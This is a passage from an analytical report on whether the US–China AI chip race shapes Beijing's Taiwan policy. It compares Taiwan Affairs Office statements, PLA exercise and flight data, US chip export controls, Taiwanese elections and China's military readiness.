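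Chinese officials who boast of self-reliance usually also invite Taiwan to cooperate. On 22 October 2025 Zhu Fenglian called for the two sides to work together in AI and other advanced fields and to resist outside challenges jointly (Xinhua's *Mainland spokesperson calls for cross-Strait joint efforts to resist external challenges* (2025)). Zhang Han made a similar offer on 1 April 2026, after Lai had said that Taiwan now belonged to a "non-red supply chain" led by the United States. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* translates the whole exchange, in which the reporter asked for comment after saying that more and more Taiwanese saw embracing the mainland as "the only viable option". Questions like that suggest the Taiwan Affairs Office has a good deal of control over which topics come up.

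The invitation is somewhat at odds with the boast, since a country that needed nothing from Taiwan's chip firms would have less reason to court them. Zhang Han's own trade figures in October 2026 showed mainland imports from Taiwan up 27.8% in nine months, to $216 billion.

Ten answers from these two years can be sorted by the themes they contain. The sorting relies on news reports and translations, which may leave out parts of the answers.

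| Date | Subject of the question | DPP harming or giving away the industry | China's technology advancing | Taiwanese firms welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | TSMC in the United States | Yes | No | No |
| 22 October 2025 | TSMC's American troubles; calls for cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 December 2025 | US-led summit | Yes | No | No |
| 1 April 2026 | "Non-red supply chain" | Yes | Yes, as a plan | Yes |
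| 17 June 2026 | Taiwan's AI chip controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 July 2026 | TSMC in the United States | Yes | No | No |
| 21 October 2026 | Taiwan's AI chip controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 28 October 2026 | Rare earths for TSMC | No | No | Yes |
| 4 November 2026 | Taiwan's chip controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | TSMC in the United States | Yes | No | No |

Taiwan's chip controls are the topic here closest to the AI race, because they would deny China hardware. Yet the three answers about them are among the friendlier ones, apart from insults to the DPP, and each includes an offer of business. If AI policy were pushing Beijing towards war, one might expect these answers to contain the angriest warnings. Beijing does have a tactical reason to stay calm, since admitting that the controls hurt would encourage Taipei and Washington to tighten them. The tone is therefore poor evidence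 that Chinese leaders don't mind the controls, but it does show that they have chosen not to answer them with threats.

China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers need. After TSMC reportedly asked suppliers to look into alternatives, Chen Binhua said that China was regulating exports, not banning them, and that the real danger to the chip industry came from those trying to contain the mainland, according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). Beijing can therefore put pressure on Taiwan's chip industry without using military force, which is one more reason not to read every dispute over chips as a step towards war.

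### Threats of force come in other answers

None of the ten answers contains a threat to use force over chips or AI. Peng Qing'en came closest in December 2025, when he said that trading away Taiwan's industries for foreign backing would "only escalate cross-Strait tensions". But he was condemning attempts to win support for separatism, with the chip industry offered in exchange, and he did not mention any military response.

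The same spokespeople readily talk about force when the subject is independence. On 12 March 2025, two weeks before the "USMC" remark, Chen Binhua promised "resolute actions" if separatists crossed Beijing's red line (Xinhua's *Mainland warns of action if 'Taiwan independence' crosses red line* (2025)). On 25 March 2026, a week before Zhang Han answered the question about supply chains, Zhu Fenglian repeated that Beijing would never promise to renounce force, and blamed the tension in the Strait on the DPP's pursuit of independence with foreign help.

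At the briefing of 17 June 2026, Chen Binhua responded to a question about Taiwan's defence budget by saying that seeking independence by arms would lead the island into an abyss and turn its people into cannon fodder (马 and 王, 2026, *国台办：只有祖国统一，台湾才能永保太平*). When asked about AI chips at the same briefing, he talked about market principles. At the 26 August briefing, Zhang Han warned that seeking independence by force would hasten its advocates' destruction, in reply to a speech Lai had given on Kinmen. *国台办：统一大势不可阻挡，“以武谋独”加速灭亡* (李 and 覃, 2026) covers four other questions from that briefing, none of them about chips.

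This separation is better evidence for the political-drivers view than an omission from an old white paper, because the same Chinese officials made the threat over a different issue in the same setting, and often in the same month.

In nearly every answer about TSMC, however, the spokesperson accuses the DPP of using chips to buy American support for independence, which is one of Beijing's legal grounds for force. The office therefore already treats chip cooperation with Washington as a separatist act, even if a minor one. If Beijing later wanted a pretext for force, it could call that cooperation a serious offense without changing the terms it uses now. AI competition could therefore affect China's decisions about Taiwan without Beijing announcing a new red line about AI, if the existing one on independence can be extended to cover chips.

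The day before the November 2026 briefing, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published an article in Foreign Affairs arguing that the United States could not win the AI contest with China without Taiwan. According to China Money Network, the State Department responded warmly. The article clearly put Taiwan on the American side of the AI race, yet Zhu Fenglian's reported remarks on chips the next day ended with a call for companies on both sides of the Taiwan Strait to work together.

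### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

Chen Wenling drew the most direct link between chips and force in a speech on 30 May 2022. She was then chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group overseen by China's main economic planning agency. She was speaking at a forum on relations with the United States, hosted by the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing. Guancha, a nationalist news site, posted the text about a week later.

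She said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan". She added that China must seize TSMC as part of rebuilding its supply chains. TSMC was hurrying to build six factories in the United States, she said, and China must not let the transfer fully succeed. AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions*, which carries Bloomberg's report, called her remarks among the most prominent so far showing how Beijing regarded Taiwan's chip industry. It also noted that TSMC had announced only one American plant at the time.

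Chen Wenling's speech deserves to be taken seriously, partly because of her standing. It contains two motives that the AI-link view relies on, which are getting the fabs for China and stopping the United States from getting the chips they make. It also conveys urgency, because each factory that TSMC finishes in America reduces what China could gain by seizing the company. These motives could well be stronger now, since she spoke before the first broad US chip controls and before ChatGPT was released.

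Her condition was drastic, however. Sanctions on the Russian scale would cut China off from much of the world's financial system, and chip controls are far less severe. Bloomberg's reporters also found the scenario hard to picture, since the West had imposed those sanctions on Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. If sanctions on China followed the same order, the war over Taiwan would have started before the sanctions that were supposed to justify it.

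The rest of the speech reads more like an attempt at deterrence than a plan. In the longer translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, Chen Wenling urged China to identify advantages that would "sufficiently scare our opponents" and slow their efforts to cut China off. Slashdot's *China 'Must Seize TSMC' If the US Were To Impose Sanctions*, quoting The Register, says that she opened by calling on the US and China to ease their hostility. eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions* suggests that she may have been replying to an American military think tank's paper, which proposed guaranteeing the destruction of TSMC's fabs if China invaded. She would have said much the same whether she wanted to deter sanctions or take the factories, so her intent can't be determined from the speech.

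The transfer she wanted to stop has gone ahead on a far larger scale than she feared. TSMC has now pledged $265 billion to the United States, according to China Money Network, and the Taiwan Affairs Office has responded with puns about "USMC". Her sanctions condition has never been met, so Beijing hasn't necessarily rejected her advice. But if Chinese leaders shared her urgency about the transfer itself, they have shown little sign of it in public for four years.

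A second piece of contrary evidence comes from Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. In January 2023 he dismissed the silicon shield in a video conference with an audience in Taipei, saying that lecturers and public officials in China had suggested that Taiwan's dominance in chips was even more reason to invade (Taipei Times' *'Silicon shield' not enough*). Pottinger's old job gave him access to intelligence that scholars don't see, which counts in the claim's favour. But this is an American's summary of what Chinese people said, and a lecturer's opinion matters much less than a general's. Even so, his account makes it hard to maintain that nobody in the Chinese system thinks this way.

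### Scholars on chips and on ruling Taiwan

Chinese scholars who write about chip policy also propose responding to American controls by building the industry at home. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, the Peking University professor Lu argues for a closed domestic supply chain in which Chinese chip companies buy from each other. Lu expects the controls to make this easier, since companies that cannot buy abroad have to use domestic suppliers. He also proposes using access to China's huge market to limit the controls. If the government followed his advice, China would need Taiwan's fabs less every year.

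Another group of scholars writes about how China would govern Taiwan after taking it, a subject that might be expected to include plans for TSMC. In August 2024 researchers at a think tank in Xiamen, across the Strait from Taiwan, published a paper urging Beijing to set up a shadow government for the island at once. They acknowledged that Taiwanese opposition to reunification was growing and that many Chinese officials barely understood the island. Blanchette and McGregor (2026) report in *After the Invasion* that the paper circulated briefly and then disappeared from China's internet. They stress that it was not official policy. Its disappearance also shows roughly how far such commentary is allowed to go.

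Their longer study, the Lowy Institute's *After annexation*, draws on Chinese academic and policy writing from 2019 to 2025. The writers it covers worry mostly about control: loyalty tests for officials, new schoolbooks, surveillance, and how to keep separatism from coming back. When they discuss taking the island, they look to precedents such as the Communists' 1948 siege of Changchun, which split the defenders' leadership, and Russia's annexation of Crimea. One of them, Zhou Zhihuai, says reunification is not like buying vegetables at the market and "cannot be bargained over", which suggests he does not see Taiwan as an industrial asset to acquire.

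McGregor and Blanchette found no detailed public plan for TSMC from the party or scholars. They also write that there is no evidence that a desire to control TSMC drives Beijing's designs on Taiwan, and quote an American analyst who thinks Beijing's appetite for the island "would be just as strong if Taiwan was a poor, agrarian society". Given Chen Wenling's speech, "no evidence" goes a little too far, and it would be fairer to say that there is no public evidence of this motive from anyone who would make the decision.

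The same study also contains evidence for the other side. Chinese scholars understand the value of Taiwan's technology companies and see them as tools for "strategic decoupling" from the United States and its allies. Beijing could use them this way without nationalising TSMC, by controlling where the chips went or using its hold on the minerals that chipmakers need. So at least some people in China have thought about Taiwan's chips as a weapon in the wider contest, though they discuss using them after China has gained control of Taiwan. This might make control more valuable, but whether it affects the decision to attack remains open.

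Jin Canrong, a Renmin University professor known for provocative remarks, treats TSMC in a similar way. If reunification came through war, he said, some industries "might be taken back, possibly including TSMC", and put under a provincial party committee. He presents seizure as a result of the war, which does not show that China would go to war to get TSMC.

Scholars are also more open than spokespeople about the purpose of inviting Taiwanese firms. Sheng Jiuyuan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiaotong University found that supply chains across the Strait have been weakening since the US–China trade war began, and they want the government to deepen Taiwan's dependence before it fades. Scholars in this literature see economic ties as a way to make resistance harder. No spokesperson mentions it, but this means American chip policy can affect Beijing's choices. If export controls and Pax Silica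 pull Taiwan's chip firms away from China, Beijing loses one of its peaceful means of pressure and has less reason to wait.

The military's thinking is the hardest to judge from published work. The Lowy Institute's study quotes a 2013 paper by Hu Shihong, of a PLA political institute in Xi'an, who argued that the central government may use force against any region that tries to break away, including by referendum. Hu's argument is entirely about separatism. The paper was written long before the AI race, so it doesn't show how PLA planners now regard TSMC. McGregor and Blanchette call the published literature "a floor, not a ceiling", because it leaves out classified plans and internal assessments, and because scholars cannot print everything they think.

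### How much can silence prove?

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AI matters to Beijing's decisions on Taiwan. Officials then say nothing to connect the two. How far should that person's belief fall? It depends on how often officials would stay silent in each case. Say they would stay silent 80% of the time if AI mattered, because admitting it would embarrass them, and 95% of the time if it didn't. (All the numbers here are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

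P(AI matters | silence) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 0.27

So the belief drops only from 30% to about 27%.

The ten answers together are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the spokespeople work from a common script. Once one of them has left AI out of the threats, the others are likely to do the same. Multiplying the same ratio ten times would wrongly treat the answers as independent and push the belief down to 7%.

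The 80% chance of silence is also debatable. It is probably too low for a hidden wish to own the fabs, since Beijing would almost never admit to one. But it is too high for a red line about American AI policy, because Beijing would want Washington to know about it. If the chance of silence about such a red line is 40%, then silence lowers the probability that one exists from 30% to 15%.

Other kinds of evidence would move the belief by different amounts, starting from 30% each time:

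| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if AI matters | Chance if it doesn't | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokespeople never link AI to force | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| A spokesperson does link them | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| A well-known commentator links them | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| A leaked internal debate on when to attack leaves AI out | 20% | 95% | 8% |
| A leaked internal debate gives AI as a reason to hurry | 80% | 5% | 87% |

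Chen Wenling's speech belongs in the third row because China has so many professors and economists that one of them would probably have called for seizing TSMC eventually, whatever Xi thought. On these numbers, her speech and the spokespeople's silence cancel out, and the belief returns to 30%. A reader who thinks commentators at her level speak only with approval from above has reason to give the speech more weight.

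### Evidence that would count for more

The leaks in the table are the strongest evidence because officials have less reason to pretend among themselves. The most useful leak would be a speech in which Xi told senior officers why a date had moved. If he said that an American lead in AI left China less time, that would be stronger evidence than any number of press briefings. If he discussed timing at length and talked only about Taiwanese elections, missiles and the state of the army, that would be strong evidence against AI affecting the decision. Even then, a leader may exaggerate to motivate his generals, and someone may forge or plant a leak.

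Changes in military guidance would be harder to fake, but easy to misread. A plan to capture TSMC's fabs intact would not show that China would go to war for them, because any competent invasion plan also covers power stations and ports, which nobody thinks are the reason China wants Taiwan. A change in military priorities soon after a change in AI policy would be stronger evidence that AI affects China's plans for Taiwan. For example, China might set an earlier readiness date or issue new orders to stop chip shipments in the first hours of a blockade.

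Intelligence agencies may see some of this material. In March 2026 a reporter asked the Taiwan Affairs Office about an American intelligence assessment that China had no current plan to attack Taiwan by 2027 and preferred to achieve reunification without force. In the reporter's summary, the assessment linked reunification to Xi's goal of national rejuvenation by 2049 and did not mention chips. A one-sentence summary at a Chinese press conference is weak evidence, but the assessment itself comes from people whose job is to look behind public statements.

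## Does Chinese military pressure follow Taiwanese politics or US chip policy?

The evidence includes both what Beijing says about chips and what its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do around Taiwan. Large exercises are hard to hide and US chip rules have exact dates, so their timing can be compared. If the rules provoke military pressure, exercises should tend to follow new controls and become less frequent when Washington relaxes them. If Taiwanese politics provokes it, exercises should follow speeches, inaugurations and visits.

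### Nine episodes since 1995

The PLA fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, then did nothing on that scale around the island for 26 years. It has carried out eight large operations there since August 2022, counting a naval deployment in December 2024 that Beijing never announced. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) identifies most of the table's political events for 2024 and 2025 as triggers.

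| PLA operation | Reason Beijing gave | Political event shortly before | Latest major US chip tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 to March 1996, missile firings and landing drills | President Lee Teng-hui was splitting China | Lee's visit to the United States; Taiwan's first direct presidential election | None yet |
| August 2022, drills encircling Taiwan | Nancy Pelosi's visit | Pelosi in Taipei, 2–3 August | None yet |
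| 8–10 April 2023, Joint Sword | Separatists colluding with outside forces | President Tsai Ing-wen met the US House speaker in California, 5 April | 6 months earlier |
| 19 August 2023, one-day drills | The same | Lai, then vice-president, stopped in the United States | 10 months earlier |
| 23–24 May 2024, Joint Sword-2024A | Punishment for separatist acts | Lai took office, 20 May | 7 months earlier |
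| 14 October 2024, Joint Sword-2024B | Warning to separatists | Lai's National Day speech, 10 October | 12 months earlier |
| December 2024, naval deployment | None; no exercise announced | Lai's Pacific trip, 30 November to 6 December | 1 week earlier |
| 1–2 April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A | Warning to separatists | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force", 13 March | 1 week earlier |
| 29–30 December 2025, Justice Mission-2025 | Warning to separatists and outside forces | Record $11.1 billion US arms sale to Taiwan | 3 months earlier |

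All eight operations since 2022 came within three weeks of a political event involving Taiwan. Two also came within a month of a major chip rule, and none followed a chip rule alone. Beijing did not cite chips as the reason for any of them.

An analyst who starts from an exercise and looks backwards can nearly always find something that had annoyed Beijing, so this apparently one-sided evidence is weaker than it looks. Lewis (2023), in *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, ties the three biggest days of Chinese flights in 2022 to Pelosi's visit, to a US defence law with provisions supporting Taiwan, and to the Arm Taiwan Act, a bill that Congress had not passed. The unpassed bill is a weak explanation for sending 39 aircraft. The same method could support the AI-link view, because Washington blacklisted the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC ten days before the 25 December flights that Lewis ties to the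 defence law. Beijing itself blamed "escalating collusion and provocations" by Washington and Taipei that day, according to ABS-CBN News' *China's air incursions into Taiwan zone doubled in 2022*.

A fairer test is to start with the possible causes and check what followed. Tsai or Lai stopped in the United States three times between August 2022 and the end of 2024, and each time the PLA stepped up its activity within about three days of their return.

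Lai's National Day speeches offer an even better comparison. In October 2024, the PLA held the Joint Sword-2024B exercise four days after the speech. Many observers expected another exercise after the October 2025 speech, but none took place. Lin and colleagues think one reason was that Lai had left out the line Beijing most dislikes, that China and Taiwan are "not subordinate to each other". The chip dispute was at its worst that week. Washington had just extended its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing had responded with broad controls on rare earths, and on the day of Lai's speech Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. If the PLA had been responding to chip policy, it would have had good reason to hold an exercise. But Xi and Trump were due to meet at the end of the month, which gave Beijing a reason to keep things quiet whatever had angered it.

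### What followed each chip decision

The next table reverses the test by starting with US chip measures rather than Chinese military activity. It leaves out many smaller measures, such as routine blacklistings, because they are so frequent that one would fall close to almost any date.

| Date | US decision | Direction | Large PLA operation within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls | Tighter | None |
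| 17 October 2023 | Controls extended to more Nvidia chips | Tighter | None |
| 2 December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need; 140 firms blacklisted | Tighter | Naval deployment |
| 13 January 2025 | Worldwide limits on AI chip exports | Tighter | None |
| 25 March 2025 | Units of the server maker Inspur and other firms blacklisted | Tighter | Strait Thunder-2025A |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | None |
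| 13 May 2025 | Worldwide limits withdrawn | Looser | None |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved | Looser | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Blacklists extended to subsidiaries | Tighter | None |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales announced | Looser | Justice Mission-2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales | Looser | None |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on Chinese firms' use of American chips abroad | Tighter | None by the end of November |

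A large Chinese military operation followed two of the eight times the US tightened its chip export rules and one of the four times it loosened them, which is a quarter in both cases. This is little evidence that either kind of change provokes China. The 30-day windows after the eight tightenings cover about one day in seven since October 2022. If the seven operations in that period had happened at random times, an average of one would have fallen inside a window, and there would be about a one in four chance of two or more doing so.

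Justice Mission-2025 is the hardest case to reconcile with the AI-link view. Trump had announced the H200 sales, the biggest relaxation of chip policy since the controls began, only three weeks earlier. Any goodwill from that decision did not outweigh a US arms sale to Taiwan, and the PLA simulated a blockade, with live fire closer to Taiwan's shores than ever before and disruption to 857 international flights.

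Nothing in the first eleven months of 2026 belongs in the first table. The busiest day was 2 November, with 49 aircraft according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), compared with 153 on the single day of Joint Sword-2024B. Chinese military activity surged across the Western Pacific that autumn. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) describes the surge as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region, but *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concludes that several operations probably overlapped.

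The November chip rule cannot easily explain the surge, because the heaviest flying near Taiwan came in the first four days of the month, almost two weeks before the rule. No obvious Taiwanese provocation explains it either. Some PLA activity is simply training. Analysts quoted in CNA's *'Extraordinary confluence'* (2026) saw a similar cluster of activity in July, which included coast guard operations east of Taiwan, as an effort to make a wider range of operations routine.

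The PLA showed no visible reaction to the rule of 16 November. From 14 to 20 November it flew an average of four aircraft a day near Taiwan, by Connell's count. The average for the rest of the month was also about four, excluding the opening surge and the days with announced combat patrols. But China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that week, so it may have been holding back.

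### December 2024, when both causes were present

Lai left for Hawaii on 30 November 2024, then visited the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, Guam and Palau. The Commerce Department announced its new chip controls on 2 December, and Lai returned home on 6 December. On 9 December, Taiwan's military reported that China had reserved blocks of airspace off its coast and sent out naval and coast guard ships. Taiwanese officials estimated that there were about 90 ships, spread from southern Japan to the South China Sea. Beijing did not announce an exercise or explain the ships.

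Beijing opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia that same day. An advocate of the AI-link view can argue that the fleet and the investigation may have been parts of the same response to Washington.

Beijing's other actions that week make it less likely that the fleet was a response to the chip controls. On 3 December, the day after the controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. On 5 December it sanctioned 13 American defence companies over arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was already answering the chip dispute with trade measures and the Taiwan dispute with sanctions on Taiwan's arms suppliers, and the fleet fits better with its response to the Taiwan dispute.

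Earlier cases also suggest that Lai's trip is the better explanation. His stopover in August 2023 led to drills even though the US issued no major new chip rule around that time, while the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 led to no drills.

Perhaps neither Lai's trip nor the new chip controls caused China to send the fleet. Sending some 90 ships to sea takes preparation, and a Taiwanese security official told reporters that Beijing had begun planning in October. Both events were widely expected, so Chinese planners could have had either in mind. They could also have been preparing a message for Trump, who was about to take office, and waiting for an excuse to send it. In that case, the chip controls might still have made the operation larger without being the reason for it, which is consistent with the dates.

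### Aircraft before and after October 2022

Exercises are rare, but Chinese aircraft fly near Taiwan almost every day, so flights provide far more data. *Taiwan ADIZ Violations Database*, by Lewis and Brown, logs the daily reports that Taiwan's defence ministry began publishing in September 2020. The ADIZ, or air defence identification zone, is a buffer extending well beyond Taiwan's own airspace in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. The usual count covers only aircraft on Taiwan's side of the line down the middle of the Strait. Lewis and Brown warn that the ministry does not publish everything it sees.

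| Period | Aircraft entering the zone, monthly average |
|---|---|
| March–July 2022 | 82 |
| August 2022, Pelosi's visit | 446 |
| January 2023–April 2024 | about 135 |
| May 2024–December 2025, after Lai took office | 319 |

The Diplomat (2022) gives a total of 410 for the five months before August 2022, and Lewis gives the August figure. The 319 comes from Lin and colleagues, who describe it as 129% above the average for January 2022 to April 2024. That average is therefore about 139 a month. Excluding 2022, for which Lewis gives a total of 1,737, the average for January 2023 to April 2024 is about 135 a month.

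The rise in flights began with Pelosi's visit in August 2022, two months before the chip controls, and flights remained above their earlier level after the controls were introduced. Kadidal (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, dates the PLA's sustained campaign of crossing the median line to that August. Lewis counts 302 crossings in August and 261 in the next four months combined, so the pace fell over the period that included the new rules. The tightening of the controls in October 2023 did not set off a rise either. January 2024, three months later, had the fewest flights of any month from 2022 to 2025, at 64. The doubling came only after Lai's inauguration in May.

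Aircraft counts from the days around the controls point the same way, though there are only a few. *Defense News 2022.10.02* (2022), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, reported 22 aircraft near the island five days before the controls, and the ministry's 5 October release reported 33. Releases after the controls reported 12 on 9 October, 26 on the 10th, 23 on the 14th, 11 on both the 15th and 19th, 9 on both the 22nd and 23rd, and 13 on the 28th. These are scattered days, and the counts include aircraft outside the zone. The Communist Party also held its five-yearly congress from 16 to 22 October, when the PLA had reason to avoid incidents. Still, the fall in the counts is some evidence against a surge in response to the controls.

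China's daily flights near Taiwan responded to US–Taiwan relations before the chip controls existed. FPRI's *Assessing One Year of PLA Air Incursions into Taiwan's ADIZ* (2021) found that many of the larger incursions between September 2020 and September 2021 came after developments in US–Taiwan relations or Taiwan's diplomacy.

The best evidence in the flight data for the AI-link view is that flights fell in 2026, the same year Washington let Nvidia sell better chips to China. Connell counts 2,558 aircraft around Taiwan from January to November, about 233 a month. The 2025 average was 314 a month, even though it excludes aircraft that stayed outside the zone, which Connell's count includes.

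Other things changed as well, including Trump's delay of a large arms package. The decline also began before Washington had loosened chip controls very far. Incursions from May to December 2025, a period that began just after Washington restricted the H20, were 5.4% below the same months of 2024. Lin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the Trump administration's caution in dealing with Taiwan, a shift towards operations farther out at sea, and purges of senior officers. The chip sales may have helped to calm relations in general, but the incursion counts don't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

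### How Beijing did answer the chip controls

China has hardly been passive about chips. It has replied to the controls many times, and increasingly fast:

- In December 2022 it filed a complaint against the first controls at the World Trade Organization.
- In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips.
- In July 2023 it announced export licences for gallium and germanium, and on 20 October 2023, three days after Washington's second round of controls, it did the same for graphite.
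- In December 2024 it turned the gallium and germanium licences into a ban on sales to the United States, added antimony, and began investigating Nvidia.
- On 9 October 2025, ten days after the US rule on subsidiaries, it announced its broadest rare-earth controls, with individual review of exports for making advanced chips. It also opened an investigation of Qualcomm, another American chip designer.

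China's last round of economic retaliation worked, in that each side suspended its new rule for a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025. Beijing had found a measure that hurt American industry, cost little and could be lifted as part of a deal, so it has less need of a military response. Drills around Taiwan offer none of these advantages in a trade dispute, and they would probably push Congress towards stricter controls.

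China also spent heavily on making its own chips. In May 2024 it set up the third and largest round of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Only part of this spending is a response to the controls, since the fund's first round dates from 2014. In 2025, after Washington eased its controls, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and pressed Chinese firms to avoid it.

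This record shows that Chinese leaders care about chip policy. That weakens one argument for the political-drivers view, that AI is too minor to influence Beijing. The record also supports the view, because Beijing objected strongly to the controls but chose to respond somewhere other than the Taiwan Strait.

### How Taiwan's elections enter the calculation

Taiwan's presidential elections affect how much Beijing can expect to gain by waiting. In the rule for weighing motives, a KMT president raises W, the value of waiting, because talks might bring the island closer without a war. A run of DPP victories lowers it, and the DPP has won the last three elections, in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Stares and Sacks add in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that Taiwanese identity has hardened and support for unification has fallen, partly because China's crackdown in Hong Kong convinced people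 in Taiwan that Beijing's guarantees were worthless. If these changes are permanent, even a KMT government could not deliver what Beijing wants.

Beijing deals with the KMT directly. In April 2005, a month after passing the Anti-Secession Law, it hosted the KMT's chairman, Lien Chan. Ma Ying-jeou, the KMT president from 2008 to 2016, signed more than 20 agreements with the mainland and met Xi in Singapore in 2015. Beijing cut off official contact when the DPP's Tsai took office. These contacts also seem to affect when China holds military exercises. When Tsai met the US House speaker in April 2023, Ma was touring the mainland. The PLA began its exercise the day after he went home.

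None of the nine episodes happened under Ma. In 2010 the United States announced $6.4 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and Beijing suspended military talks with Washington but held no exercise around the island. Beijing thus responded more mildly to a comparable provocation when Taiwan had a friendlier president. But China's military was also much weaker then, and its relations with Washington were better, so Ma's presidency does not fully explain the milder response.

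Beijing appears to have learned to avoid military pressure when Taiwan votes. Its missile firings before the March 1996 election failed to stop Lee from winning, and many observers thought they had helped him. The low of 64 flights came in January 2024, the month Taiwan elected Lai. Connell records only one day without aircraft in November 2026, the 28th, when Taiwan held local elections. Beijing did apply pressure in other ways, imposing sanctions on Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, and putting him under investigation (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*).

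Shen lost, but the DPP won ten of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, up from five. The KMT kept eleven, including Taipei and New Taipei, but lost Taichung, the second-largest city. Voters cared mainly about local matters. Beijing responded that reunification "cannot be stopped", according to The Straits Times' *China responds to Taiwan local elections with new call for 'reunification'* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how worried Beijing should be. RUSI's *Taiwan's Local Election is Bad News for Beijing* argues that the results make Beijing's diplomatic approach look out of touch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) argues that the KMT did well enough to keep China from panicking. The second reading seems more accurate for the short term, since the KMT can still win large cities and talk to Beijing. For example, the annual forum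 between Taipei and Shanghai can continue.

The presidential election of January 2028 will matter more. Lai has an approval rating above 50% and is almost certain to run again. The KMT's strongest contender is Lu Shiow-yen, whose chosen successor has just lost the mayoral election in Taichung. The party's chair, Cheng Li-wun, favours close ties with Beijing and is the most unpopular major politician in Taiwan. The KMT will also need a deal with the smaller Taiwan People's Party to avoid splitting the opposition vote. A fourth DPP victory in a row would give Beijing more reason to doubt that patience will work, although the Council on Foreign Relations expects a confident Lai to have less need to provoke China to rouse his supporters.

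AI does play an indirect role, through Taiwanese politics. Taiwan expects its economy to grow by more than 13% in 2026, its fastest rate in almost half a century, largely because of global demand for AI hardware. That growth helps Lai, and if it wins him a second term, the AI boom will have made Beijing's peaceful option look worse, even if Chinese leaders never considered AI.

Taiwan's 2028 election could also help test the two explanations. Every broad US chip control so far has been introduced while Taiwan had a DPP president, so nobody has seen how the PLA behaves with the controls in place and the KMT in power. If the KMT won, the controls stayed and the exercises stopped, the case that politics drives the pressure would be considerably stronger. If the exercises continued, that case would be harder to defend.

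### Where the dates are little help

The record of Chinese exercises tells us mainly about pressure short of war, and much less about a decision to invade or blockade. Exercises are signals, and governments may go to war for reasons they never signalled. If Chinese leaders wanted to stop American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips, they would gain nothing by holding exercises in protest at each new US chip rule, and they might lose surprise. Frequent exercises could help them, though. Stares and Sacks quote Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, warning that the "fig leaf of an exercise" could soon hide preparations for an attack.

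The sample is also small. Six of the eight tightenings brought no large operation within the period checked. If each tightening had a 70% chance of provoking an exercise, there would be only about a 1% chance of six or more passing without one. That chance rises to about 14% if each had a 50% chance of provoking an exercise, and to more than half if each had a 30% chance. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that chip rules usually set off exercises, but they could still sometimes do so.

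Comparing dates would also miss slow effects. A column in the Taipei Times argued in February 2024 that the export controls would slowly weaken the silicon shield by pushing China to find other sources of chips. In 2023, China's chip imports fell by 10.8% in volume, while its imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 14%. An effect like that builds up over ten years or more, so there is no particular date around which to check for Chinese military flights.

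## How much depends on whether China's military is ready?

China can hold a military exercise even if its forces couldn't win a war. The simplest explanation for why it has not attacked Taiwan is that the PLA isn't ready, which has nothing to do with chips or AI. In the rule for weighing motives, readiness mainly affects p, the chance that an attack succeeds. If Beijing expects its forces to keep improving, that also raises W, the value of waiting.

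### What an invasion or a blockade would take

The Taiwan Strait is about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point. To invade Taiwan, the PLA would need to control the air and sea around the strait. It would then have to break through Taiwan's shore defences and build up troops on the beach faster than Taiwan could attack them. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which came out in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024, gives the fullest public account of how close the PLA is to being able to do this.

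The clearest gap is in ships. The units most suited to an assault are six army amphibious brigades, four marine brigades and an airborne corps of six brigades. At roughly 5,000 soldiers per brigade, they total about 80,000, against Taiwanese armed forces of about 170,000. China would have to send many ordinary units across after them, and the Pentagon judged that it almost certainly lacks the military ships and aircraft to do so on a large scale. The Pentagon also did not see the navy adding many landing ships.

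China's navy trains with civilian ferries that vehicles can drive on and off, so a count of warships understates what China could send. Ha (2026) writes in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that Beijing is also probably getting better at mobilising civilian resources for military use. But ferries unload best at a working port, and Taiwan would try to wreck its own ports before China could use them.

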